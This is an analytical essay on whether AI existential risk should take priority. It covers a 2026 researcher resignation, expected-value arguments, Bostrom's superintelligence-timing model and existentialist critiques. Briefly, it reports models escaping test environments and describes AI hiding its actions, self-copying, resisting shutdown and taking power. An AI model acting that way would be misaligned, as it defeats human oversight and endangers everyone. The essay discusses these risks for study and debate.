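# Should existential risk from AI take priority? Objections from meaning, probability and expected value

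## What the disagreement is about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or other permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Some philosophers, AI researchers and company executives think this possibility deserves a large share of the world's attention now. Others think this attention is a mistake. Some of these critics regard the catastrophe as fiction, while others doubt that anyone can put a probability on it, or that probabilities multiplied by stakes should decide what people work on. Still others, drawing on existentialist philosophy, object to weighing human concerns on a common scale at all.

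### The dispute of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had worked in AI research for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for only about four months at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people that can also build its own successors. That summer, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, both companies had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

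In his most alarming sentence, Coxon wrote that those who build AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the end of the ...". The 10% figure that was soon attached to his warning came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend). Hubinger backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", in a post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Commentators merged the two statements, although Coxon's covers the period to about 2030 and Hubinger's the period to 2036. The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, attacks an estimate of a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030, which Hubinger never gave.

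Support came from senior people, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and told the BBC that 10% was a not unreasonable estimate. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the whole thing as a "doom loop". Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 got 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026) draws this comparison in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* but warns against reading much into the difference. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein coined the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it. Such a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one.

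Critics answered quickly, and many called the alarm a distraction from the harm AI already does. The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, listed fraud, deepfakes and the violation of artists' copyright among the dangers that urgently need laws. Richard Seymour went further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising the importance of their own work. The suspicion was natural because Anthropic was then weeks from selling shares to the public. But it fits Coxon poorly, since he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested.

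### What counts as an existential risk

Part of the disagreement is about what "existential risk" means. Some authors mean only extinction. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" for the chance that AI kills everyone. A scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, describes in Scientific American how his team set out to learn whether AI could wipe out humanity, not just cause society to collapse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk*, uses a broader definition that covers any risk threatening either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

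Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why extinction alone is a poor definition of existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must be dying out early. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* also need not be a disaster if equally intelligent and sentient successors take its place. And some outcomes seem about as bad as extinction although people survive them. A war or pandemic might leave a remnant at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might use new technology to control the whole world permanently. Greaves therefore explores definitions on which an existential catastrophe is anything roughly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She concedes that this benchmark is open to dispute. On some theories of population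 ethics, it is unclear how bad it is if future people never come to exist, and others give so much weight to suffering that an early end might not count as a loss, though people who hold these views can still fear a permanent tyranny.

The event that a probability of x-risk refers to depends on the definition. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a post by Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week. He wrote that without better alignment he expected humanity to lose control of a superintelligence permanently, and that "most people could die". This falls short of x-risk as Gowers uses the term, because some people would survive, but a permanent loss of control could count as x-risk in Bostrom's sense even if nobody died. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a poll of AI researchers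 whose question combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers don't show how many respondents expected deaths. The broad sense is more useful for asking what deserves priority, with "extinction" reserved for the narrower event.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two routes to existential catastrophe. In the first, people misuse a powerful system, for instance to design a biological weapon they could not have made unaided. In the second, the system pursues something other than what its developers wanted, which may happen because they shape its behaviour through training and cannot simply write its aims into it. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a capable enough system would have reason to hide what it is doing, copy itself and resist being shut down. If it also helped to design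 its successors, its abilities might grow faster than anyone could check them. It could then cause harm by the same means as deliberate misuse, such as a new pathogen or a crippling attack on infrastructure, or power could gradually pass to it until people could no longer reverse the transfer.

### Expected value and subjective probability

The usual argument for taking such a possibility seriously, even if it is unlikely, runs through *expected value*: the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a health agency can pay for a vaccination drive that will certainly save 10 lives, or for a research project with a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving none. The expected value of the project is

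0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 20 lives,

twice that of the drive. An agency that follows expected value pays for the research, although the research will most likely save nobody and cannot, whatever happens, save exactly 20 people.

Gowers gives a similar calculation for AI. He had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety, and he reasons that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. This is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, because 0.001 times a world population of about 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. If it means a thousandth of an existing 10% risk, the figure drops to about 820,000. That is still many lives for a small institute to save, but the tenfold difference shows how much the estimate depends on the probability used.

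Shendruk points out that the odds of dying in an air crash are based on more than a century of aviation records, and that AI extinction has no such record. Hubinger's figure is a *subjective probability*, a number for how strongly someone believes something, whether or not frequencies exist to support it. One common way to give such a number meaning is through betting. If my probability of rain tomorrow is 10%, I should consider ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. This test doesn't work for extinction. Bostrom (2002) notes in a footnote to *Existential risks* that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because no winner could collect.

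Subjective probabilities have to obey rules: whoever gives extinction a 10% chance must give survival 90%, and must revise both as evidence arrives. But two people can follow these rules and still start with very different estimates. Ball complains that Hubinger's number seems to come out of thin air, "which is not how probabilities work". That is true of the probabilities an insurer uses. A subjective probability can be legitimate without data on past cases, though that doesn't show it is a good one. Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Inside a laboratory, as Axios explained, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

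### Longtermism and existentialism

Gowers counts only people who are alive now. *Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority today. Its defenders reason that people who will live in a thousand years matter as much as people living now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that some choices made now will determine whether they exist or how well they live. For a longtermist, extinction would end eight billion lives and prevent everything that would have come afterwards, and the loss of that future may be far greater than the loss of those lives. As Gowers's calculation shows, one can care about AI risk without accepting any of this. A longtermist may also think that some other danger is worse than AI.

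*Existentialism* is a family of philosophies that start from the individual's finite life, freedom and responsibility for giving it meaning. Kierkegaard, Heidegger, Sartre and Beauvoir usually count as existentialists, though they disagree about much. Existentialists treat *finitude*, the fact that human lives end in death, as a condition of meaning. Because time runs out, taking up one project means giving up others, which is part of why the choice matters. The "existential" in "existential risk" refers to the continued existence of humanity, or of a future worth having, and does not come from this tradition.

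### Four claims that critics run together

The critics of September made, between them, at least four separate claims:

- The risk is not real.
- The risk may be real, but nobody can justify a probability for it.
- The probability is good enough to use, but it should not set priorities.
- Ranking human concerns by calculation is itself the mistake.

Ball's article contains versions of the first three within a few hundred words: he calls the scenarios fantasies, rejects Hubinger's number, and wants lawmakers to attend to present dangers. A critic may argue each as a fallback for the one before, using "even if", but cannot consistently assert all of them at once. Saying that the risk is not real means giving it a probability of roughly zero, and someone who believes that no probability can be justified must reject that one too.

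Critics who flatly deny the risk need an answer that explains how AI could kill everyone. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) argues that this explanation is still needed even if machines become superintelligent and want to take over. The RAND team took up this problem, asking whether an AI could succeed and leaving aside whether it would try. The companies' motives for warning about AI don't show that the warnings are false, since insiders could be telling what the philosopher LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, calls a "true lie", a warning that is true even though they don't believe it. Marcus rejects extinction by 2030, but he accepts that AI poses many real risks and expects superintelligence eventually. His argument against extinction does little to rule out a permanent loss of control.

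Explaining how AI could cause an existential catastrophe does little to answer the objection that nobody can justify a probability, because that objection already allows that a catastrophe might happen. The defender has to show either that forecasts of unprecedented events carry some information or that people can decide sensibly without a number. Shendruk calls the published estimates "a hunch with a percent sign". If she is right, neither 10% nor 0.001% has any support, and the lack of a justified estimate doesn't show that the risk is small. LaBossiere, for example, says he is not qualified to calculate the risk, but he worries that it is real and thinks that not knowing is itself a reason to stop the companies.

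Other critics could accept Hubinger's figure and still decline to put AI first. A climate scientist might stay in her field because she knows how to do some good there and doesn't know what would make a superintelligence safer. Someone else might hold that we still have duties to people whom AI is harming now, even if more people could be harmed in other ways, or might distrust expected value when the stakes are vast and the probabilities small. Marcus thinks a decade of talk about doom has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. More accurate forecasting would not settle these objections; answering them requires ethics, decision theory, and evidence about what warnings and safety research achieve. The objections don't imply that the risk is unreal, since each makes sense even if the risk is 10%.

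The existentialist objection does not depend on how high the risk is. On this view, a person who asks which concern has the highest expected value has already stepped outside the life in which anything concerns her, and has let a formula make a choice that she must make herself. A defender of calculation might reply that time and money are limited, so people who refuse to rank their concerns still rank them by what they do, or that nobody can lead a meaningful life without first being alive. Whether or not those replies succeed, the objection does not imply that humanity is safe or that people should leave AI alone. Hajdari (2026), in *'A gamble with our lives'*, reports that Coxon ended his thread by asking researchers still at the laboratories whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He was asking what they were prepared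 to be responsible for, and did not give a probability.

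## The expected-value case for giving the risk priority

Behind Gowers's estimate of eight million expected lives is a general argument with four premises:

1. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone, or permanently ruined humanity's prospects, would be vastly bad.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. People can lower that probability by acting now.
4. People should do whatever has the most expected value.

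The conclusion is that reducing the risk should take priority over other ways of doing good. This follows only if the third premise is more than barely true. Because the fourth premise compares options, the work must lower the risk by enough, per dollar or per hour, to do more good than the same money or time could do elsewhere. Spending on a 10% risk that nobody can change achieves nothing, so a cheap precaution that would halve a 1% risk is worth far more. How much the work must lower the risk depends on whose welfare one counts.

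### Counting everyone who might ever live

The best-known version, in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), counts future people. Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the first could have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable, which is at least another billion years.

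Bostrom puts a number on that future. If a billion people can live on Earth sustainably at any one time, and a normal life lasts about a century, then the planet has room for

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Now suppose that some project reduces the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. That is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸, and the expected gain is

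10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. The same project would save 80 expected lives if only the eight billion people alive today counted. Bostrom regards 10¹⁶ as the cautious figure, since it leaves out settlement of space and minds that run on computers. Including both, he gets at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He then allows this estimate only a 1% chance of being right, shrinks the risk reduction to a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, and still finds it worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His own inputs in fact give a result ten billion times larger again. At this scale the slip changes nothing.)

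For this calculation, Bostrom explicitly assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. Someone who thinks that failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody will reject the 10¹⁶ figure regardless of probability.

In support of the second premise, Bostrom reports that people who have studied the matter typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, but he concedes that these figures rest heavily on subjective judgement. He relies more on humanity's track record. Humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so the risk from nature in any one century must be small, but it has no such record with technologies it is only now inventing. A reassuring analysis doesn't settle the matter, because the analysis may be wrong. Suppose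 a study puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the study contains a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. This shows that a risk can be worth attention without a precise estimate, but it doesn't provide an estimate for AI, and whether anyone can justify one is a separate dispute.

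Bostrom draws from this a rule of thumb he calls *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and says that there are other moral ends.

Greaves and MacAskill turned this line of thought into a general thesis. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend two claims. One is that effects on the far future matter most to how good our options are, and the other is that they matter most to what we ought to do. Both are meant to hold even if the "far" future begins a hundred years from now. The argument needs the expected number of future people to be huge, and it needs people today to be able to affect them in a lasting way. On the first point the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives a deliberately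 cautious calculation. Give humanity a mere 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the expected number of future people is

0.001 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴,

or 100 trillion. With any real chance of spreading into space or creating digital minds the number rises, and Greaves and MacAskill conclude that every reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴.

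The second point is harder to establish because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in states of the world that persist once they begin. Extinction is the obvious example, and permanent rule by an AI that doesn't care about people would be another. Applying the argument to AI requires an assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion dollars of safety research lowered the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. With 10¹⁴ expected future people, that would save a billion lives in expectation, at a dollar each. With 10²⁴, each dollar would save ten billion lives. Such calculations raise the worry about Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous stake determines what one should do.

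### Counting only people alive now

A defender can avoid that worry by leaving future people out. Take eight billion people, a 1% risk of extinction, and work that removes a tenth of the risk:

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 8,000,000 expected lives.

This matches Gowers's result. With Hubinger's 10% instead of 1%, the same proportional cut would save 80 million lives in expectation. The calculation doesn't depend on population ethics or space settlement, and its probabilities are similar in size to those people buy insurance against.

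The case for reducing existential risk has a much smaller margin if it counts only people alive now. Spending a billion dollars to reduce the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 80,000 expected lives among them, at $12,500 each. The discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a benchmark: anyone who can reduce existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion, or roughly $3,000 a life, saves lives more cheaply than the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends most highly. By this standard the imagined research programme is a good cause but not the best one, and a donor who counted only the living should give to GiveWell's charities instead. If the same billion bought five times as much safety, the research programme would be the better choice. So for people who leave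 out future generations, the argument depends on the third premise, about how much safety money buys, for which there is little evidence.

### What a government should pay

Governments usually ask whether a measure's benefits to their own citizens exceed its costs. That is a much easier test to pass than being the cheapest way in the world to save a life.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that democratic governments cannot base their catastrophe policy on the longtermist argument, which appeals to the value of the far future. If reducing existential risk by one in a hundred million is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives, a government that followed the argument would have to accept almost any sacrifice by its people to achieve that reduction. They add that governments don't need the argument, because standard cost-benefit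 analysis already justifies preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They propose that governments fund every preventive measure that passes such an analysis, plus whatever more their citizens are willing to pay for out of concern for future generations.

One can object that this sets the bar too low. Many people with no interest in 10¹⁶ future lives would still think it especially terrible for their own generation to end human history, and might accept real hardship to prevent it. But if citizens do feel that way, the second part of the rule lets them express that preference.

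In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the cost-benefit approach to AI alone. He notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, this amounts to about 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year.

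The 5% is an upper limit because it assumes that the spending eliminates the risk. If it eliminated only half the risk, half as much spending would be justified, and if nobody knew how to make AI safer, none would be. Jones builds a model that allows for this, and in most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no value. He also compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3% risk would have justified spending up to $30,000 a person, several times what the country gave up.

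The method works less well for large risks, because figures like $10 million come from how people trade money against small ones, for instance when they take a dangerous job for extra pay. At Hubinger's 10%, the same multiplication implies that every American should pay $1 million, which is more than most of them have.

A bigger difficulty for the priority claim is that the tests justify very different amounts of spending. Cutting a 1% risk to 0.9% would save about 340,000 expected American lives, worth $3.4 trillion at the official value. A philanthropist who counts all eight billion people and compares the result with GiveWell's charities should pay no more than about $23 billion for the same cut. Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, make a strong case that governments should spend far more than a token amount if the risk is anywhere near 1% and money can reduce it. But many other things would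 also be worth doing at $10 million a life, so their results don't show that AI should come first.

### The same method can favour building it

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies expected value to people alive now and argues for building superintelligence fairly soon. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette that critics of AI development often cite. Surgery may kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so before long. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might be able to cure both.

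His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as

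(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Few people would take that bet, and Bostrom doesn't recommend it. He goes on to ask how long it pays to wait if safety research makes the launch less dangerous every year. In this version everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before the launch, to match the 40 years. The best policy is to wait for as long as a year of research removes more danger than a year of ordinary deaths adds. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The first year's research brings it down to 18%, a gain of two points. Over the same year 2.5% of people die, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss is close to two points as well. It is barely worth waiting at all, and the model says to launch after eight months. Here are some of its other results:

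| Yearly fall in the risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk | 99% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

A long delay is worthwhile only when the danger is great and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it achieves nothing, there is no point in waiting.

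Later versions of the model add that people may care less about the distant future, that life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer, and that a person's tenth century of life may be worth less to them than their first. These additions favor more caution in some cases and less in others, but the acceptable risks are still startlingly high. With all three included, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best choice under the model is to wait 8.4 years and then launch, even though the launch would still have about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

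Bostrom's most practical suggestion is to move quickly until the system exists, then pause briefly before putting it to full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up once developers can test the finished system, then slow down as they use up the easier improvements. A few months or years of delay once the system exists would therefore improve safety more than the same delay earlier. He warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban, and he says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

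### Where the reversal comes from

Bostrom's conclusion depends mostly on leaving out future people. Suppose a delay reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On his figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, that would save 10¹⁴ lives in expectation, while about 62 million people die each year at the present rate. The delay would be worth it even if it lasted more than a million years. Bostrom acknowledges that his earlier work showed that very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint, and he leaves that analysis for another paper.

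Even modest concern for later generations can lengthen the best delay before launching superintelligence. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about a thousand years, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch would be about 6%, down from nearly 19%.

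In the same discussion, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Another participant, who posts as habryka, pointed out that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations, who were also all going to die, to stake everything on very slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the restriction to existing people, all things considered, but regards it as one component of a sensible moral view and thinks it useful to see where it leads. That is a fair defence, and the paper states the restriction near the start and again in its conclusion. The mathematician Olle Häggström still read the paper as a call to hurry. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he is older than most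 people in the model and by its logic should be more impatient than they are.

The assumption of 1,400 years of life matters almost as much. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would drop from 97% to 33%. Discounting the future has a similar effect. At 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years about as much as 18, which lowers the limit to around 44%. The model also assumes that everyone would get the treatment and that nothing worse than death can happen. Several participants in the discussion thought that a superintelligence controlled by a few powerful people might keep everyone else alive in conditions they would not choose. The case for hurrying also weakens if medicine can extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts this and models a steep fall in ordinary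 mortality, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is.

The model's death rate is also too high. A 2.5% chance of dying each year would mean 200 million deaths annually in a population of eight billion, more than three times the number implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. The average person has about 40 years left, but the model treats the risk of dying as the same every year, when most of those deaths are decades away. This greatly exaggerates the harm of a short delay. With the real death rate over the next few years, the eight-month wait would become several years, even for someone who cared only about people alive today.

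Counting future people doesn't justify waiting forever, however. Bostrom's 2013 paper includes permanent stagnation among existential catastrophes, so a ban that permanently kept humanity from technology it could have had would be one too. Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder looked for the point at which further delay adds as much danger from these sources as it removes from AI. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole to take. He found that selfish actors who want to survive should accept more risk than that, so better safety techniques might lead them to launch AGI sooner, without lowering the total danger.

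Bostrom opens his paper by opposing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". But he describes them as regarding superintelligence as almost certain doom, and people who believe that can accept his method and still oppose launching superintelligence soon. In his table, the best choice at a 99% risk that research does nothing to reduce is never to launch. If research removes 1% of the danger each year, the best choice is to wait 35 years, even with no weight on future generations. By Bostrom's account, Yudkowsky and Soares do seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and they suggest using the time to create genetically enhanced researchers who might be able to make it safe.

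## The existentialist objection to ranking concerns by calculation

Bostrom, Gowers and Jones disagree about whose lives to count and how much to spend on saving them, but they all put a value on lives, multiply it by a probability and compare the results. Existentialist writers attacked this procedure in the 1940s, when it was used to judge wars and revolutions, and a few critics have since applied their arguments to existential risk. The arguments concern mortality, calculation, the sacrifice of living people, and responsibility. Someone could accept one and reject the rest, and not all of them count against worrying about AI.

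### Would a life without danger still matter?

In *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) complain that they have never seen anyone in the field of existential risk discuss what "existential" means. They think this matters because existentialists spent a century describing how people live with the knowledge that they will die. They draw from that tradition the view that neither God nor nature nor history guarantees that a life has meaning. On this view, a person has to make sense of a life that is short and exposed to accident, and caring about something goes together with being able to lose it. They cite the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that a being without anxiety would have to be infinite, and that the idea of such a being is self-contradictory.

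Their argument against Bostrom runs roughly as follows:

1. Things matter to people because people are vulnerable and will die.
2. Bostrom's programme aims, in the long run, to replace vulnerable human lives with secure posthuman ones.
3. Success would therefore destroy the condition that made the human lives matter in the first place.

They conclude that Bostrom's proposals amount to a case to "de-existentialize the human". To support the second premise, they cite his goal of "technological maturity". Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach it as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, and they take him to mean that humanity would fail by remaining merely human. They compare the result to playing chess against a program that always wins, and doubt that anyone is still playing a game once the outcome is certain.

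*X-risks and Existentialism* (Alessandri 2020, in New Philosopher) opens with Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling*, whose fictional author scolds men who want to "go further" than faith, when faith is a task for a lifetime. One could say the same to people who want to go further than a human life before they have managed to live one.

The Marxist philosopher Ray Brassier, who shares Bostrom's wish to remake human beings but not his politics, asks what is "reasonable about accepting birth, suffering, and death as ineluctable facts". According to Schuster and Woods, Brassier thinks people who resist such remaking assume a delicate balance between what humans are given and what they make of it, and he sees no such balance. Human lives already depend on tools and engineering, so he would rather use both to make life more just. His question is a good one, because smallpox was a given for most of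 history, and few people think life lost any of its meaning when doctors eradicated it.

Schuster and Woods answer that Brassier believes the universe has no purpose, so he can hardly claim that reason obliges anyone to redesign humanity. They add that a condition can be open to change without everything about it needing to change. Their best answer is that the technologies for remaking people might escape collective control, and then nobody could undo their effects. But AI safety researchers have the same worry, that people will irreversibly lose control of a powerful technology.

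Schuster and Woods don't defend vulnerability for its own sake either. They credit care and technology with making recent catastrophes, such as the Covid-19 pandemic, survivable. So they accept reducing danger and object to abolishing it, but they don't say where reduction becomes abolition. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years falls well short of abolition. It corresponds to a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%, and at that rate everyone still dies eventually. A life of 1,400 years can therefore have meaning if meaning requires only that life end. Anyone who thinks a meaningful life must be about as short as life is now needs to explain why 80 years is right and 40 or 400 would be wrong.

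The argument also doesn't challenge the claim that it would be terrible if AI killed everyone. Mortality may be a condition of meaning, but that doesn't make it better to die at 30 of an engineered virus. If things matter only to vulnerable beings who care about them, killing all such beings would end everything that matters, so the first premise is itself a reason to prevent extinction.

Hans Jonas, who had studied under Heidegger, drew almost this conclusion. He thought that humans had evolved a capacity for responsibility, and that their first responsibility was to keep that capacity in existence. One of his rules, which Schuster and Woods quote, is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He denied that there was any duty to perfect humanity or to end all suffering. Jonas therefore argues for a duty to prevent extinction without calculating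 expected value or appealing to a posthuman future.

Schuster and Woods admire Jonas but think "all future time" is too long a horizon for politics, and suggest that about 100,000 years might be better. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of ten billion lives a century, that period would still include ten trillion lives. Schuster and Woods would refuse to make this calculation, but extinction is not a minor concern even over their shorter horizon.

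Schuster and Woods's argument weakens the case for building superintelligence more. A reader who accepted it would stop counting the centuries of extra life in Bostrom's recent models and the computer-based minds in his 10⁵² future lives. That would leave the eight billion people alive now and their ordinary descendants, and there would be much less reason to gamble with their lives without a long posthuman life to gain.

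### Humanity as a stock to manage

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, a lecture from the early 1950s, Heidegger argues that modern technology is distinctive in the way it makes things appear. He accepts as correct the ordinary view that technology is a means to human ends, but thinks it misses this. In his example, the old wooden bridge over the Rhine joined the banks and left the river as it was, while a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. Even the scenery becomes something a holiday company can order for a tour group.

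*Standing-reserve* is Heidegger's term for whatever appears only as something on call for further use. *Enframing* is his term for the way of encountering the world in which everything appears as standing-reserve. This includes people, and his examples are the talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's supply of patients. He considers enframing a more basic threat than lethal machines because it drives out every other way of encountering things. He also describes a circle in which people want to master technology more urgently the more it threatens to slip out of control.

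Hecker (2018), in the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, concludes that from Heidegger's standpoint the whole field of existential risk research is "technological behaviour", which answers the fear of losing control with a search for more control. Researchers in the field describe technologies as "dual-use", meaning that people can put them to good or bad ends. When a technology threatens disaster, they look for better mastery of it, through safer designs or a better order in which to develop inventions. They treat natural disasters similarly. Hecker quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who remarks that people must once have died of cold while lying on top of the materials for a fire. Deutsch sees lack of knowledge as the real cause of their deaths.

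The objection has three premises. Ranking by expected value requires treating people as units to add up and trade off. Treating people this way means encountering them as what Heidegger calls standing-reserve. Anyone who encounters people only in this way can no longer notice what the sum leaves out. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives illustrates what Heidegger might have had in mind, since Bostrom calculates how many people the Earth can support much as an engineer might calculate the yield of a reservoir.

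The second premise is the weak one. A parent who asks how likely a vaccine is to save her child is calculating, but she doesn't regard the child as a resource. Some readers of Heidegger trace the technological outlook to a craving to dominate nature, or to a dream of perfecting human life. Hecker argues that existential risk research needs neither motive, because it can start from the common-sense desire to survive.

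Heidegger's own judgements are another reason for doubt. He had supported the Nazi regime, and after the war he described mechanised agriculture and the extermination camps as "essentially the same". The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that this made the murder of the Jews look like one event among many. Hecker allows that Heidegger may have meant only that both belong to modern technology, not that they were equally wrong. Even on that reading, Heidegger's analysis gives no basis for deciding which to stop first.

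According to Hecker, Heidegger nowhere indicates that preserving human life is a cause worth struggling for, although extinction would also end the reflective, non-calculating thought he wanted to protect. Günther Anders, a former student of Heidegger's who campaigned against nuclear weapons, protested that the real task was to secure human beings, not "being". Hecker thinks Heidegger neglects survival, while risk researchers neglect what the search for control might do to people, since almost any other loss looks secondary next to extinction.

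Heidegger's description of the circle is easier to defend than his neglect of survival. The circle is visible in Bostrom's suggestion of pausing to make a finished superintelligence safe, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of genetically enhanced researchers, which would mean engineering people in order to control a machine. Fitting this pattern doesn't make either proposal wrong, but a reader of Heidegger would at least ask what such a project does to the people it is supposed to protect. Calculating expected value would not lead anyone to ask this unless someone had already included those effects in the calculation.

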